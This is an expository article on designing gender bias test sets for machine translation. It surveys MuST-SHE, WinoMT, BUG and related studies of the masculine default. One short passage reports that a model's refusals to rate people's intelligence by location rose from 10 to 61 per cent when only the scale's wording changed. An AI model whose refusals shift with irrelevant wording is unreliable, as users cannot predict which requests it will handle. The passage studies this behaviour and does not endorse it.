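# Designing gender bias test sets from naturally occurring language, with varied phenomena and balanced masculine and feminine cases

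## Gender in translation and what a test set has to measure

A gender bias test set is a collection of sentences for checking whether a language system treats references to women differently from references to men. Many of these sets test machine translation, because some languages require a translator to state a person's gender where the original sentence leaves it out. If the system gets the gender wrong, a woman who uses it to translate her biography may have to correct one masculine form after another, work that a man with the same career would not face. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) class this as a poorer quality of service for women in their survey of the field, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, and add that such output also makes women less visible in translated text.

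*Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) introduced MuST-SHE, a test set created by researchers in Trento, Italy, and briefly specified what an ideal test set of this kind should contain. The sentences come from TED talks, and each requires the translator to choose a feminine or masculine form for at least one English word that has no gender. The first release covered translation into Italian and French. According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler, which maintains the test set, the current release adds Spanish and has 3,367 items, each with an audio segment, its transcript and a translation. A separate German extension followed in 2023.

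### How languages mark gender

Languages differ widely in how often speakers have to mention gender. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues sort them into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, show gender only in a few basic words, such as Finnish *sisko* (sister) and *veli* (brother). English is a notional gender language. It has "he" and "she", words such as "mother", and a few nouns such as "actress", but its articles, verbs and nearly all its adjectives don't change with gender. In grammatical gender languages, such as Italian, French, Spanish and German, every noun has a gender and the words around it change form to match.

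The grammatical gender of a word for an object is only a convention. The word for "moon", for example, is masculine in German and feminine in French. For people, grammatical gender normally follows the gender of the person, so only words about people matter for measuring bias. Two short English expressions show how much gender marking the four languages require.

| Language | "a good teacher" (feminine / masculine) | "I was born in Mumbai" (feminine / masculine) |
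|---|---|---|
| French | *une bonne enseignante* / *un bon enseignant* | *je suis née à Mumbai* / *je suis né à Mumbai* |
| Italian | *una buona insegnante* / *un buon insegnante* | *sono nata a Mumbai* / *sono nato a Mumbai* |
| Spanish | *una buena profesora* / *un buen profesor* | *nací en Mumbai* (one form) |
| German | *eine gute Lehrerin* / *ein guter Lehrer* | *ich wurde in Mumbai geboren* (one form) |

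The English phrases "a good teacher" and "I was born" do not mark gender. In the French, Spanish and German versions of "a good teacher", all three words change with the teacher's gender. In Italian, the noun *insegnante* stays the same and only the article and adjective change. For "I was born", Italian and French combine the verb "to be" with a participle that agrees with the subject's gender. Spanish uses a simple past tense that does not mark gender, but it does mark gender in "I am good", which is *soy buena* for a woman and *soy bueno* for a man. German does not mark gender in either sentence, and "I am good" is *ich bin gut* for both women and men.

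These details affect what a test set can contain. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2023) extended MuST-SHE to German in *Test Suites Task* and looked for sentences in which speakers refer to themselves without revealing their gender in English. They found only 46 for a set of 200, and thought the most likely reason was the grammar of German verbs and adjectives.

A word's referent is the person it refers to. A gender-marked word has a form that shows feminine or masculine gender, as *nata* and *nato* do. A gender cue is anything in the input that shows the referent's gender, such as "she", "mother" or a name. Names are the least reliable of these. Bentivogli and colleagues accept "Paul" as a cue. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender, treats names as uninformative unless they belong to a well-known public figure, because naming customs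 vary between cultures and a name may not match the pronouns a person prefers.

"My mum was born in Mumbai" is an unambiguous case because the word "mum" is a gender cue, so the Italian participle must be *nata*. "I was born in Mumbai" is an ambiguous case, in which speakers refer to themselves and the text gives no cue to their gender. MuST-SHE labels ambiguous cases Category 1 and unambiguous cases Category 2. Ambiguous cases still have a correct answer in the test because the people who compiled the set know who gave the talk. A system that works from the recording may be able to use the speaker's voice, but a system that receives only the transcript has no evidence of the speaker's gender. In both categories, an item is a feminine case if its correct output needs feminine forms for a person, and a masculine case if it needs masculine forms.

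### The masculine default

In a 2014 article, the historian of science Londa Schiebinger complained that a commercial translation system had repeatedly called her "he" when translating one of her interviews, although the text mentioned several times that she was a woman. She attributed the error to "he" occurring more often on the web. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) recounts that she put the problem to engineers from Google and other language experts, who listened for about twenty minutes and said they could fix it. After reviewing 133 papers from the years since, it concludes that the problem remains unsolved.

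The pattern Schiebinger noticed is now called masculine default, a system's tendency to produce masculine forms when it has no gender cue or ignores one. Researchers can measure it by translating sentences without cues and counting the masculine and feminine forms in the output. Rescigno and colleagues did this by translating English sentences from MuST-SHE into Italian with two models. In each model's output, 250 references that had no gender in English were given one. TowerLLM, a language model adapted for translation, made 215 of them masculine and 35 feminine. The older translation model mBART made 221 masculine and 29 feminine. Where the English did show gender, outright errors were fewer but also mostly favored the masculine. mBART turned 25 feminine references into masculine ones and only 2 masculine references into feminine ones.

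A second measurement comes from Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*. They took WinoMT, a test set of sentences written to a fixed pattern about people in various occupations, and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". Three seven-billion-parameter models then translated the sentences into Italian. Two chose the masculine about 85 per cent of the time. The third, which was further trained to follow translation instructions, chose it 75 per cent of the time. On the original sentences, all three models were still right more often about men than about women. The widest gap was 81 per cent correct for men and 23 per cent for women, so the pronoun often failed to change the output.

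Larger commercial systems show the same bias. Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, translated sentences about occupations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender, into Spanish and French. All 15 systems favoured masculine forms, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate. The most extreme case was "housekeeper", which the systems often made masculine although women hold 96.5 per cent of those jobs in the Basque Country. The systems date from 2025 or earlier and the sentences cover only occupations, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models handle ordinary speech.

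Not every masculine form in these counts is necessarily a mistake. Murillo and colleagues point out that Spanish and French grammar treats the masculine as the ordinary form when gender is unspecified, so convention favors the masculine, as the training data does. Human translators also have to choose a gender when the source doesn't specify one. Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* never says whether the cook is a man or a woman, and translators into five grammatical gender languages made different choices. Rescigno and colleagues consider any single choice of this kind acceptable and take a lopsided total as the evidence of bias. A test therefore needs many cases and a way of counting them by gender.

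### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal it

Developers usually score translation systems on a general collection of sentences with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation. Although this is a reasonable way to track overall quality, both the score and the sentences make it a poor measure of gender bias.

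Gender-marked words make up a small part of any text. Even in MuST-SHE, where every item contains at least one, Bentivogli and colleagues count about 2,000 among roughly 30,000 words, or one word in fifteen. The share would presumably be lower in a general test set. A system could therefore get much better or much worse at translating gender with little change in its BLEU score.

In their own experiment, BLEU did not reflect an improvement in the translation of feminine words. They built a system that transcribes English speech and then translates the transcript, and a second version that also received a label giving the speaker's gender. On English to French, both versions scored 32.2 BLEU, but the share of feminine gender-marked words translated correctly rose from 39.6 per cent without the label to 53.8 per cent with it. For Italian, the share rose from 33.7 to 44.7 per cent while BLEU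 fell slightly, from 24.1 to 23.8.

BLEU also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose the reference is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* (I was born and brought up in Mumbai, said by a woman). One system writes *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*, which makes the speaker a man. Another writes *Sono nata e cresciuta in India*, which loses the city. Each output shares four of its six words with the reference. BLEU also compares longer sequences, and the two outputs would differ there, but only because of the position of the wrong words, not their meaning.

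The same weakness makes improvements hard to interpret. Before 2020, several researchers added gender information to the input of translation systems and reported higher BLEU scores. Bentivogli and colleagues object that these gains cannot safely be credited to better handling of gender, since any other improvement in the translation would also raise the score. One of the earlier groups used manual analysis to link its gains to gender.

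The remaining problem is that ordinary collections of text and speech contain more men than women. In Europarl, a corpus of European Parliament debates often used in translation research, women speak 30 per cent of the sentences. In MuST-C, the larger collection of TED talks from which MuST-SHE was drawn, about 70 per cent of the speakers are referred to as "he", as Savoldi and colleagues note in their work on German. A system that gave all of those speakers masculine forms would be correct for about 70 per cent of them without using any evidence of their gender. If the test data share the imbalance of the training data, a bias learned in training can raise a system's score.

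### The case for a dedicated test set

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sun, Gaut and colleagues (2019) concluded that gender bias needs its own test data. They argued that standard evaluation sets often contain the same imbalance that an evaluator wants to detect, and that the output of a complex system depends on so many factors that the data must isolate the effect of gender. They called collections that do this Gender Bias Evaluation Testsets, or GBETs. One common design compares how well a system does on two inputs that differ only in gender, such as "He went to the park" and "She went to the park".

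All four sets they listed were in English, and none was for translation. Researchers had constructed the sentences in three of them, while the fourth, GAP, took its sentences from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues expected the complaint that constructed tests are artificial, and replied that if people can avoid mistakes due to gender bias, machines should too. That is a fair reason to count an error on a constructed sentence as an error, but it does not show how often the same error would occur in sentences that people actually say. The 2020 specification took a different approach to this point.

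Before MuST-SHE, WinoMT and similar translation test sets used constructed sentences, mostly about occupations. Bentivogli and colleagues thought these gave a narrow picture and could lead to unreliable conclusions. They were also dissatisfied with studies of real speech and subtitles, which had too few gender-marked words or no way to isolate them. One of these studies used a single female speaker, which ruled out any comparison with men.

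Their description of an ideal test set takes up only two sentences, but it contains five separate claims:

- The data should occur naturally, which means that someone spoke or wrote the sentences for a purpose other than the test.
- The sentences should show a variety of gender phenomena, beyond a single construction or a list of job titles.
- The test should avoid forced predictions, where it leaves the system only a choice between feminine and masculine, whatever the input supports.
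- Feminine and masculine cases should be equal in number, and there should be enough of both.
- The result should separate the accuracy of gender translation from the system's overall performance.

Some of these are properties that a compiler can give a test set, and others are benefits that should follow. Bentivogli and colleagues ask for natural and varied data to avoid forced predictions, and for equal numbers of masculine and feminine cases to separate gender from general quality, but neither benefit is guaranteed. The sentence about being born in Mumbai comes from a real talk, yet a system that translates it word for word into Italian must still choose between *nata* and *nato* without any evidence in the text. A balanced set scored with BLEU alone would still mix gender errors with every other kind, so separating them depends on the scoring method as much as on the choice of sentences.

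## Forced predictions and over-controlled sentences

Bentivogli and colleagues associated forced predictions with "over-controlled procedures" but defined neither term. The constructed sets they criticised have two different problems. In some, the original sentence gives no gender, but the translation normally states one. In others, the original gives the gender, but the sentences are so alike that they test only the choice between the masculine and feminine forms of one noun.

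### When the original gives no gender

The Hungarian sentence *ő egy mérnök* can mean "he is an engineer" or "she is an engineer", because *ő* means both "he" and "she". Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 1,019 job titles into short sentences of this kind in 12 languages and translated them into English with Google Translate. Masculine pronouns appeared in 58.9 per cent of the translations, feminine pronouns in 11.8 per cent and neutral pronouns in 15.9 per cent. The rest had no pronoun the researchers could identify. For jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the feminine share was 4.2 per cent. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) reports a similar result for Turkish sentences about occupations, where four commercial systems used feminine pronouns between 1.1 and 5.1 per cent of the time.

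No single translation here is wrong, since the Hungarian allows either pronoun. To call the translations biased as a whole, an evaluator needs a standard from outside the sentences. Prates and colleagues used US employment figures, on the assumption that a system may repeat an imbalance in society but should not exaggerate it. Women made up about 41 per cent of workers in the occupations on their list, but even among the translations with a gendered pronoun, only about 17 per cent were feminine.

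Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used other standards. They compared translations from Hungarian with the share of women in each job in both countries concerned, and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as feminine or masculine. They found bias against both genders, but much more often against women.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, took the view that the best translation keeps the gender open. They combined 735 Korean job titles and 324 words or phrases of praise and criticism with an informal or a formal expression for "he or she", and with a polite or a plain sentence ending, which made 4,236 sentences. Their score for a set of sentences is

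√(*p*<sub>w</sub> × *p*<sub>m</sub> + *p*<sub>n</sub>)

where the three terms are the shares of translations that are feminine, masculine and neutral. A system that always writes "the person" gets 1, and one that always writes "he" gets 0. A system that never writes a neutral form can get at most 0.5, by splitting evenly between "he" and "she". Google Translate averaged 0.30, Naver Papago 0.25 and Kakao's translator 0.12.

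"Forced" is slightly misleading for these results, because English has neutral options, which both groups of researchers counted. More than half of Google's translations from Basque had a neutral pronoun, so a system could avoid choosing a gender. This is much harder in Italian, because *nata* and *nato* have no neutral counterpart in ordinary use. The sentence about Mumbai showed that natural data alone can't prevent this kind of forced prediction.

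### A single noun in a fixed frame

The Occupations Test does indicate the friend's gender. *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* (Escudé Font and Costa-jussà, 2019) builds the test's 1,000 English sentences from one template: "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk." The job varies, and "him", "Mary" or "John" can replace "her". The score depends on whether the Spanish translation uses *amiga* or *amigo* for "friend".

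They used the test to compare translation systems with different word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Some embeddings had been "debiased", using a procedure meant to remove gender associations. Every system was right at least 99.9 per cent of the time with "him" and "John". Here are the results for five of the ten systems on the feminine sentences, with their BLEU scores on ordinary news text.

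| Embeddings | BLEU | "her": *amiga* (%) | "Mary": *amiga* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 29.78 | 99.8 | 69.5 |
| Standard, input side | 30.21 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Standard, both sides | 30.62 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| Debiased, input side | 30.16 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Debiased, output side | 30.09 | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The systems translate news almost equally well, yet their results with "her" range from 2.6 to 100 per cent. Many of the scores lie close to one end of the scale, probably because the frame never changes and a system uses the same form of "friend" with nearly every job. A thousand such sentences then provide much less evidence than a thousand varied ones, perhaps little more than a handful of varied ones would.

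The narrow score also misses other errors in a sentence. For a female refrigeration mechanic, several systems wrote *mi amiga trabaja como mecánico de refrigeración*, which uses the feminine word for "friend" but a masculine job title. This counts as correct because only the word for "friend" is scored. Just one of the ten systems wrote the feminine *mecánica*.

### How WinoMT works

WinoMT is the best-known constructed set for translation. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) made it for *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* by combining two English tests of pronoun resolution, Winogender (720 sentences) and WinoBias (3,168). Each of the 3,888 sentences mentions two people by their roles and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" shows that the doctor is a woman.

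The sentences come in "he" and "she" versions, with about 1,820 of each, plus 240 with a neutral pronoun. WinoMT also labels roles as stereotypical or anti-stereotypical according to US labour statistics. A female nurse is stereotypical and a female doctor anti-stereotypical, and the two groups are equal in size. The evaluation has four steps:

1. Translate all the sentences into a language with grammatical gender.
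2. Use alignment software, which matches words across the two languages, to find the translated noun for the person the pronoun refers to.
3. Determine that noun's gender from its form or its article, with grammar software for the language.
4. Compare the result with the gender of the English pronoun.

This produces three scores. Accuracy is the percentage of nouns with the right gender. The gender gap is the F1 score for masculine cases minus the F1 score for feminine cases. For feminine cases, F1 combines the share of women to whom the system gave feminine forms with the share of its feminine forms that referred to women. The stereotype gap is the score on stereotypical roles minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues describe this as a difference in F1 too, but Kappl (2025) found in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* that their published code calculates it from accuracy.

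The software sometimes gets the gender wrong. In a check by native speakers, it agreed with them 87 per cent of the time on average, while they agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. The system also has no correct answer for a few nouns. Spanish *sastre* (tailor) and French *soldat* (soldier), for example, have no feminine form, according to Stanovsky and colleagues.

They tested four commercial and two academic systems on up to eight languages. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show what can be learned from the three scores.

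| System and target language | Accuracy (%) | Gender gap | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, German | 74.1 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Google, French | 63.6 | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Amazon, Hebrew | 50.5 | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| Google, Italian | 39.6 | 32.9 | 21.5 |
| SYSTRAN, Ukrainian | 28.9 | 22.4 | 12.9 |

The highest accuracy was Microsoft's 74.1 per cent in German, and in many other cases the systems did little better than guessing. Every system did better on stereotypical roles in every language. Every gender gap favoured men except Microsoft's in German, which was zero. That system would have looked fair in a test that compared only women with men, although it was much less accurate when a person's job went against the stereotype.

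Stanovsky and colleagues then added "handsome" before the masculine nouns and "pretty" before the feminine ones. Google Translate had translated "the baker" as the masculine *el panadero*, even though the same Spanish sentence later called the baker *ella* (she). With "the pretty baker", it wrote *la panadera bonita*. Over the whole set, accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish, from 37.7 to 48.9 in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 in Ukrainian. The pronoun already gave the gender in these sentences, so the adjective should not have affected the translation.

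### The argument against constructed sets

Bentivogli and colleagues' objection depends on several claims about the sentences, and these claims fit some test sets better than others.

One problem is that the sentences follow too few patterns. This is clearly true of the Occupations Test, which uses one sentence frame, and of Prates and colleagues' test, which uses one per language with few exceptions. WinoMT describes many different situations but repeatedly uses the same arrangement of two people and a pronoun.

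The sets also deal mostly with occupations. Cho and colleagues include words of praise and criticism, and Prates and colleagues tried 21 adjectives, but the Occupations Test and WinoMT score only nouns for people. A system could do well on both and still get the participle wrong in *sono nata*. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also criticizes the two tests for checking only whether a noun agrees with a pronoun.

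WinoMT's sentences are also unusual. People seldom identify two strangers only by their jobs and then rely on a pronoun to show which one they mean. *Evaluating and Improving the Coreference Capabilities of Machine Translation Models* (Yehudai, Cattan and colleagues, 2023) examined translations of 50 sentences from BUG, a collection of naturally occurring English sentences about people in various professions. In 45 of the Hebrew translations and 33 of the French, no second person or thing called for a different gender, so most of these natural sentences lack the difficulty that WinoMT's sentences are built around.

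Finally, developers can fit a system to the test. Stanovsky and colleagues expected WinoMT to be easy to overfit and wanted to add natural examples to it. Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego (2020), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation*, mention work that reduces bias by training a system further on constructed sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine nouns. If those sentences resemble WinoMT's, a better score may show only that the system has learned the sentence pattern.

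If these claims are right, conclusions from a constructed set may not hold for ordinary language. Bentivogli and colleagues argued this in 2020 but did not test the same systems on both kinds of data.

### The same systems on constructed and natural sentences

Yehudai and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They ran six translation systems on WinoMT and on 1,717 BUG sentences, in six target languages, and measured how often the noun for a person and the pronoun referring to them had the same gender in the translation. Most systems did better on the natural sentences. Google, for instance, scored 65.5 per cent on WinoMT and 89.2 per cent on BUG for French. The researchers' explanation is that most BUG sentences are easy to pass because they don't mention another person.

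The systems also ranked differently on the two sets. In Spanish, French, Hebrew and Arabic, mBART50 had the best score of the six on WinoMT and the worst on BUG. In French, it scored 73.3 per cent on WinoMT, where the others ranged from 63.2 to 69.3, and 76.0 per cent on BUG, where the others ranged from 86.0 to 90.3.

This result supports the worry about constructed data, but it does not show that rankings by gender accuracy would also reverse. The measure is consistency, so a translation that turned a woman into a man throughout would pass. The WinoMT ranking is also a little less certain because the published figures for two of the other models are identical in all six languages, which looks like a copying error.

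### What happens when the wording changes

Another way to test a constructed set is to reword its sentences without changing anything relevant to gender. If the set measures bias, the score should stay about the same.

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, did this with Winogender, one of the two sources of WinoMT. They replaced words with synonyms, or added a harmless adjective or a clause such as "who just returned from the beach". They measured bias by how often a system linked the pronoun to a different person when "he" became "she". A system using the language model SpanBERT seemed less biased than the small version of another model, UnifiedQA, on the original sentences, but more biased when an adjective was added before the occupation. Selvam and colleagues suggest that systems have tendencies unrelated to gender and occupation, such as linking a certain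 pronoun to the nearest person, and that the test counts these as bias.

Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, found similar instability in four other language tasks. They made 40 rewordings of templates that test whether a system judges the emotion in a sentence differently for women and men. Thirteen led to a different conclusion from the original template. Of these, nine removed a significant bias, three created a significant bias, and one reversed the direction of the bias. In another task, a model filled in the blank in "[person] is [trait]". It associated 22 per cent of positive traits more with men than with women. The figure rose to 67 per cent when "is" became "was", and fell to 6 per cent with "can be described as".

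Later work has found the same sensitivity. For example, *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) reports gender associations in the language model BERT with one group of templates and none with another.

Unlike these experiments, Cho and colleagues' Korean tests involved translation. With the informal expression for "he or she", 20 per cent of Google's translations were feminine, and the score was 0.40. With the formal expression and the same jobs and descriptions, no translation was feminine and the score fell to 0.06. The two expressions are not perfectly equivalent, since the informal one implies that the person is no older than the speaker. But neither indicates gender, so a researcher's estimate of the bias would have depended heavily on which one they used.

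Evidence on recent models is thinner. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, checked whether two closed models looked fairer only under a test's original wording and found that they did not. Rewording mainly changed how often one of them, GPT-6 Luna, refused to answer. When asked to rate the intelligence of people in different places, it refused 10 per cent of the time under the original wording and 61 per cent when the rating scale was reversed.

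These studies are good evidence against ranking systems by a score from a few templates. They are weaker evidence for using natural sentences, because none of the researchers reworded natural sentences to see whether those scores would change less. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using more templates, which might solve much of the problem. Selvam and colleagues add that even test sets collected from real text usually consist of sentences chosen for a known structure, which could make their scores fragile for the same reason.

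### The case for control

The main advantage of a constructed set is that it can isolate a cause. If a system translates "the baker" as masculine in two sentences that differ only in having "he" or "she", the pronoun did not affect the noun's gender. Two sentences from different TED talks will also differ in topic, length and vocabulary, any of which could explain why a system translated only one correctly. The experiment with "pretty" depends on the same control, because it compares each sentence with a copy that has one extra word.

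Researchers can use this control to find faults they might otherwise overlook. One proposed remedy for bias labels a person's gender in the input. Savoldi and colleagues describe how Saunders and others tested it on a version of WinoMT that also marks the second person in each sentence. The label tended to push both people toward the same gender, but a test that scored only the labelled person would have recorded an improvement.

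A pair of sentences cannot always show whether a system chose the wrong gender because of a stereotype or because it could not work out whom the pronoun refers to. *WinoPron* (2024), a revision of Winogender, tries to separate these two explanations, which a plain count of errors combines. WinoMT's stereotype labels also help, since a system that was merely bad at pronouns would not be expected to do better with female nurses than with female doctors. Savoldi and colleagues point out that natural sets such as MuST-SHE treat all gender-marked words alike and so cannot show whether a system is spreading stereotypes. Natural sentences can be given stereotype labels too, but this takes more work.

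The difference can affect how researchers judge a remedy. Savoldi and colleagues report a case in which extra training on gender-balanced Wikipedia biographies helped systems produce more feminine forms overall. The training was less effective on WinoMT's constructed anti-stereotypical sentences, which revealed a weakness that the overall improvement could have hidden.

Constructed sets are also easy to extend. WinoMT needs no human translations, so adding a target language requires only software that can recognise gender in it. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) added Czech and Polish in this way. However, researchers cannot calculate BLEU on WinoMT without reference translations, as Saunders and Byrne (2020) note in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*. They have to measure general translation quality on other data.

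To test speech translation, Costa-jussà and colleagues recorded an American woman reading all 3,888 sentences aloud. The resulting set, WinoST, has about six hours of audio and can be used to test translation from English into any language with suitable grammar software. When they tested a speech translation system in four languages, accuracy ranged from 37.3 per cent in Italian to 51.0 per cent in German. Because WinoST has only one voice, it cannot be used to test whether a system treats female and male speakers differently. MuST-SHE can, and Costa-jussà and colleagues consider the two sets complementary.

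Changing the source language takes more effort, but it can test whether systems still make gender errors when the source noun specifies gender. Kappl's WinoMTDE consists of 288 German sentences adapted from WinoMT, half about women and half about men, with stereotype labels based on German employment figures. German marks gender on the noun, as in *die Managerin* (the female manager), so a system can identify the person's gender without resolving a pronoun. Google Translate still translated *die Managerin* into Spanish as the masculine *el gerente*. Its accuracy for Spanish was 66.8 per cent, while the language model GPT-4o-mini reached 95.8 per cent. Across six systems and seven target languages, the average gender gap was 11.9 points in favour of men. The set is small and one person assigned the stereotype labels, but missing gender information cannot explain these errors.

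### Presence and absence of bias

Rudinger and colleagues (2018), who introduced Winogender in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, wrote that such sentences can reveal gender bias in a system but cannot show that the system is free of it. Savoldi and colleagues note the same limitation in constructed sets. Selvam and colleagues' experiments suggest that even a finding of bias needs some caution, since a harmless change of wording can make an apparent bias disappear.

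The second half is just as true of natural sets. A system that translated every sentence in MuST-SHE correctly could still fail on a construction missing from the selected talks, on jobs that seldom come up in TED talks, or in a language the set does not include. No finite collection can rule out all of these failures, and Savoldi and colleagues accept that every test set is only a proxy for what researchers want to measure.

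Unlike constructed sentences, natural data can provide an estimate of how often a system makes gender errors in a particular kind of real language. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the sentences the compilers choose represent that language.

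## What counts as naturally occurring data and how it is collected

A sentence counts as naturally occurring if someone spoke or wrote it for a purpose other than the test. This definition concerns only the sentence's origin. Compilers can still change the sentence a good deal before using it to test a system, so naturalness is a matter of degree.

### Degrees of naturalness

The most natural test set would consist of unfiltered text, such as complete talks or articles. Google's Translated Wikipedia Biographies is close to this, with 138 passages of 8 to 15 English sentences and professional translations into German and Spanish. Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) point out in *MT-GenEval* that some of these sentences may give no information about gender in either language. Such sentences are useless for measuring gender accuracy, but keeping them lets the set reflect how often gender comes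 up in this kind of text.

Most compilers instead search a large body of text for sentences that mark gender. MuST-SHE's compilers found the TED sentence "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" this way. The speaker was telling an audience about her life, and the compilers did not change her words, so the sentence meets the definition. The mix of sentences is less natural, because every item in MuST-SHE has at least one gender-marked word and about half need feminine forms, which is not true of TED talks in general. A system's error rate on MuST-SHE therefore applies only to the selected kinds of sentence. To estimate how often someone watching a translated talk would encounter a gender error, a researcher would need a random sample of sentences, or at least a count of how common each kind is.

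A Wikipedia sentence with its pronouns changed does not meet the definition. For MT-GenEval, Currey and colleagues had annotators rewrite sentences about women as sentences about men, and the reverse. In one pair, a girl in the Midwest is "permanently scarred by dour nuns" and a boy by dour monks, and an annotator wrote one of the two sentences. Currey and colleagues still class the set as natural, and the rewritten sentences keep the length and most of the vocabulary of real text. But an edit can also introduce the editor's assumptions. An annotator who rewrote a sentence about a female politician who had trained as a nurse made her a man and changed "nurse" to "male nurse". The instructions prohibited this because "nurse" has no gender in English.

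Text generated by a language model is even further from the definition. *MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) combines 13 small test sets for translation between English and 26 other languages. One of these sets has 640 items made from computer-generated biographies. A biography of a Congolese theologian who studied in Paris was not written by anyone to inform a reader, although it reads much like an encyclopedia entry apart from phrases such as "has two children namely".

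Natural-looking text such as these biographies is not always the best way to find errors. All seven systems that Robinson and colleagues tried did worst on short sentences designed around a particular difficulty. In *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria* (She came right away when she found out because she is a good librarian), for example, only the last three words show that the person is a woman, but the English translation needs "she" at the start.

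### How the Trento researchers built MuST-SHE

Bentivogli and colleagues chose MuST-C as their source because of its sound quality and the variety of its speakers, who include enough women even though most are men. They then worked through these steps:

1. They studied 2,500 randomly chosen sentence pairs, each an English sentence and its translation, to see how gender appears in the talks.
2. They turned the rules of gender agreement into regular expressions, which are search patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. They adapted the patterns to each language, each category and each gender.
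3. To find a wider range of words, they compiled lists of 50 adjectives for people in Italian and another 50 in French, as well as more than 1,000 English occupations.
4. They checked the results by hand and removed pairs with no gender phenomenon. They kept every sentence that worked in both languages, then chose the rest to balance the categories, the genders of the forms and the genders of the speakers.
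5. They checked each audio segment and corrected any that did not line up with the text.
6. A linguist labelled each item with its category, the gender of its forms, the speaker's gender and all the gender-marked words in the translation. The linguist also wrote a swapped reference, a copy of the translation with those words in the opposite gender, for use in scoring.
7. A second linguist assigned the categories again and wrote another swapped reference without relying on the first linguist's work.

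In the second step, for example, a pattern might look for "I was" in the English and *sono* followed by a word ending in *-ata* in the Italian. It would find *sono nata* (I was born) whatever the rest of the sentence was about. A looser pattern for any feminine participle would also return sentences about cities and companies, because the usual Italian words for both are feminine. Someone therefore had to read the results. The occupations came from the same US list that Prates and colleagues used in their templates, so the two approaches share some vocabulary but not sentences.

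The two linguists never disagreed about Category 1. For Category 2, Bentivogli and colleagues report disagreement of around 0.03 per cent and say they removed those few cases. This figure is probably a slip, since 0.03 per cent of the 964 Category 2 items in the first release, across both languages, is less than one item. A proportion of 0.03, or 3 per cent, would fit better. Either way, the categories were easy to apply. The swapped references were harder, with disagreement in about 11 per cent of cases. All of these disagreements were oversights, such as a missed word, and the linguists could settle them. A single annotator would probably have left many of these errors in the test set.

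A test set also needs a source for each speaker's gender, because an ambiguous case has no correct answer unless the speaker's gender is known. *Annotation of MuST-C talks with speakers' gender information* describes how researchers at Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) labelled all 2,545 talks in one version of MuST-C. They used the pronouns in each speaker's public TED profile, reasoning that speakers accept these pronouns and would most likely want a translation to match them. They add that pronouns do not establish a person's gender identity.

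| | First release | Current release |
|---|---|---|
| Italian items | 1,062 | 1,095 |
| French items | 1,074 | 1,108 |
| Spanish items | none | 1,164 |
| Total | 2,136 | 3,367 |
| Speakers | 273 | 295 |
| Common subset for comparing languages | 696 | 1,040 |

The Italian part of the first release had 560 ambiguous and 502 unambiguous cases, and the French part had 612 ambiguous and 462 unambiguous cases. In about half of the unambiguous cases, the speaker and the person referred to have different genders. A system that gave every word the gender of the speaker's voice would therefore fail on many of them.

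Fondazione Bruno Kessler has replaced the MuST-SHE test set three times since 2020, most recently in September 2023, so two papers that report MuST-SHE scores may not have used exactly the same sentences. The set is also under TED's licence, which allows free non-commercial use but not the distribution of altered versions. Anyone who wanted to publish rewritten MuST-SHE sentences, as Currey and colleagues did with sentences from Wikipedia, would need permission.

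### BUG and its grammatical patterns

Manual work limits the size of MuST-SHE. In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) automated most of the process and collected 108,419 English sentences. Their dataset, BUG, supplied the natural sentences that Yehudai and colleagues compared with WinoMT.

Levy and colleagues derived 14 grammatical patterns from the constructed sentences in Winogender and WinoBias. Each pattern has a pronoun and a word for an occupation, in positions that suggest they refer to the same person. One pattern is a noun followed by a relative clause whose object is "himself" or "herself", as in "the officer who distinguished himself". The patterns describe grammatical relations instead of strings of letters, so the sentences they match can differ greatly in length and wording.

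Levy and colleagues searched three collections of text with a search engine that matches grammatical structure. They then kept only sentences that mention one of 183 occupations from the US census, which excluded nouns for things and nouns such as "princess" that already specify gender.

| Source | Sentences | With feminine pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80,045 | 20 |
| PubMed abstracts (medical research) | 24,307 | 34 |
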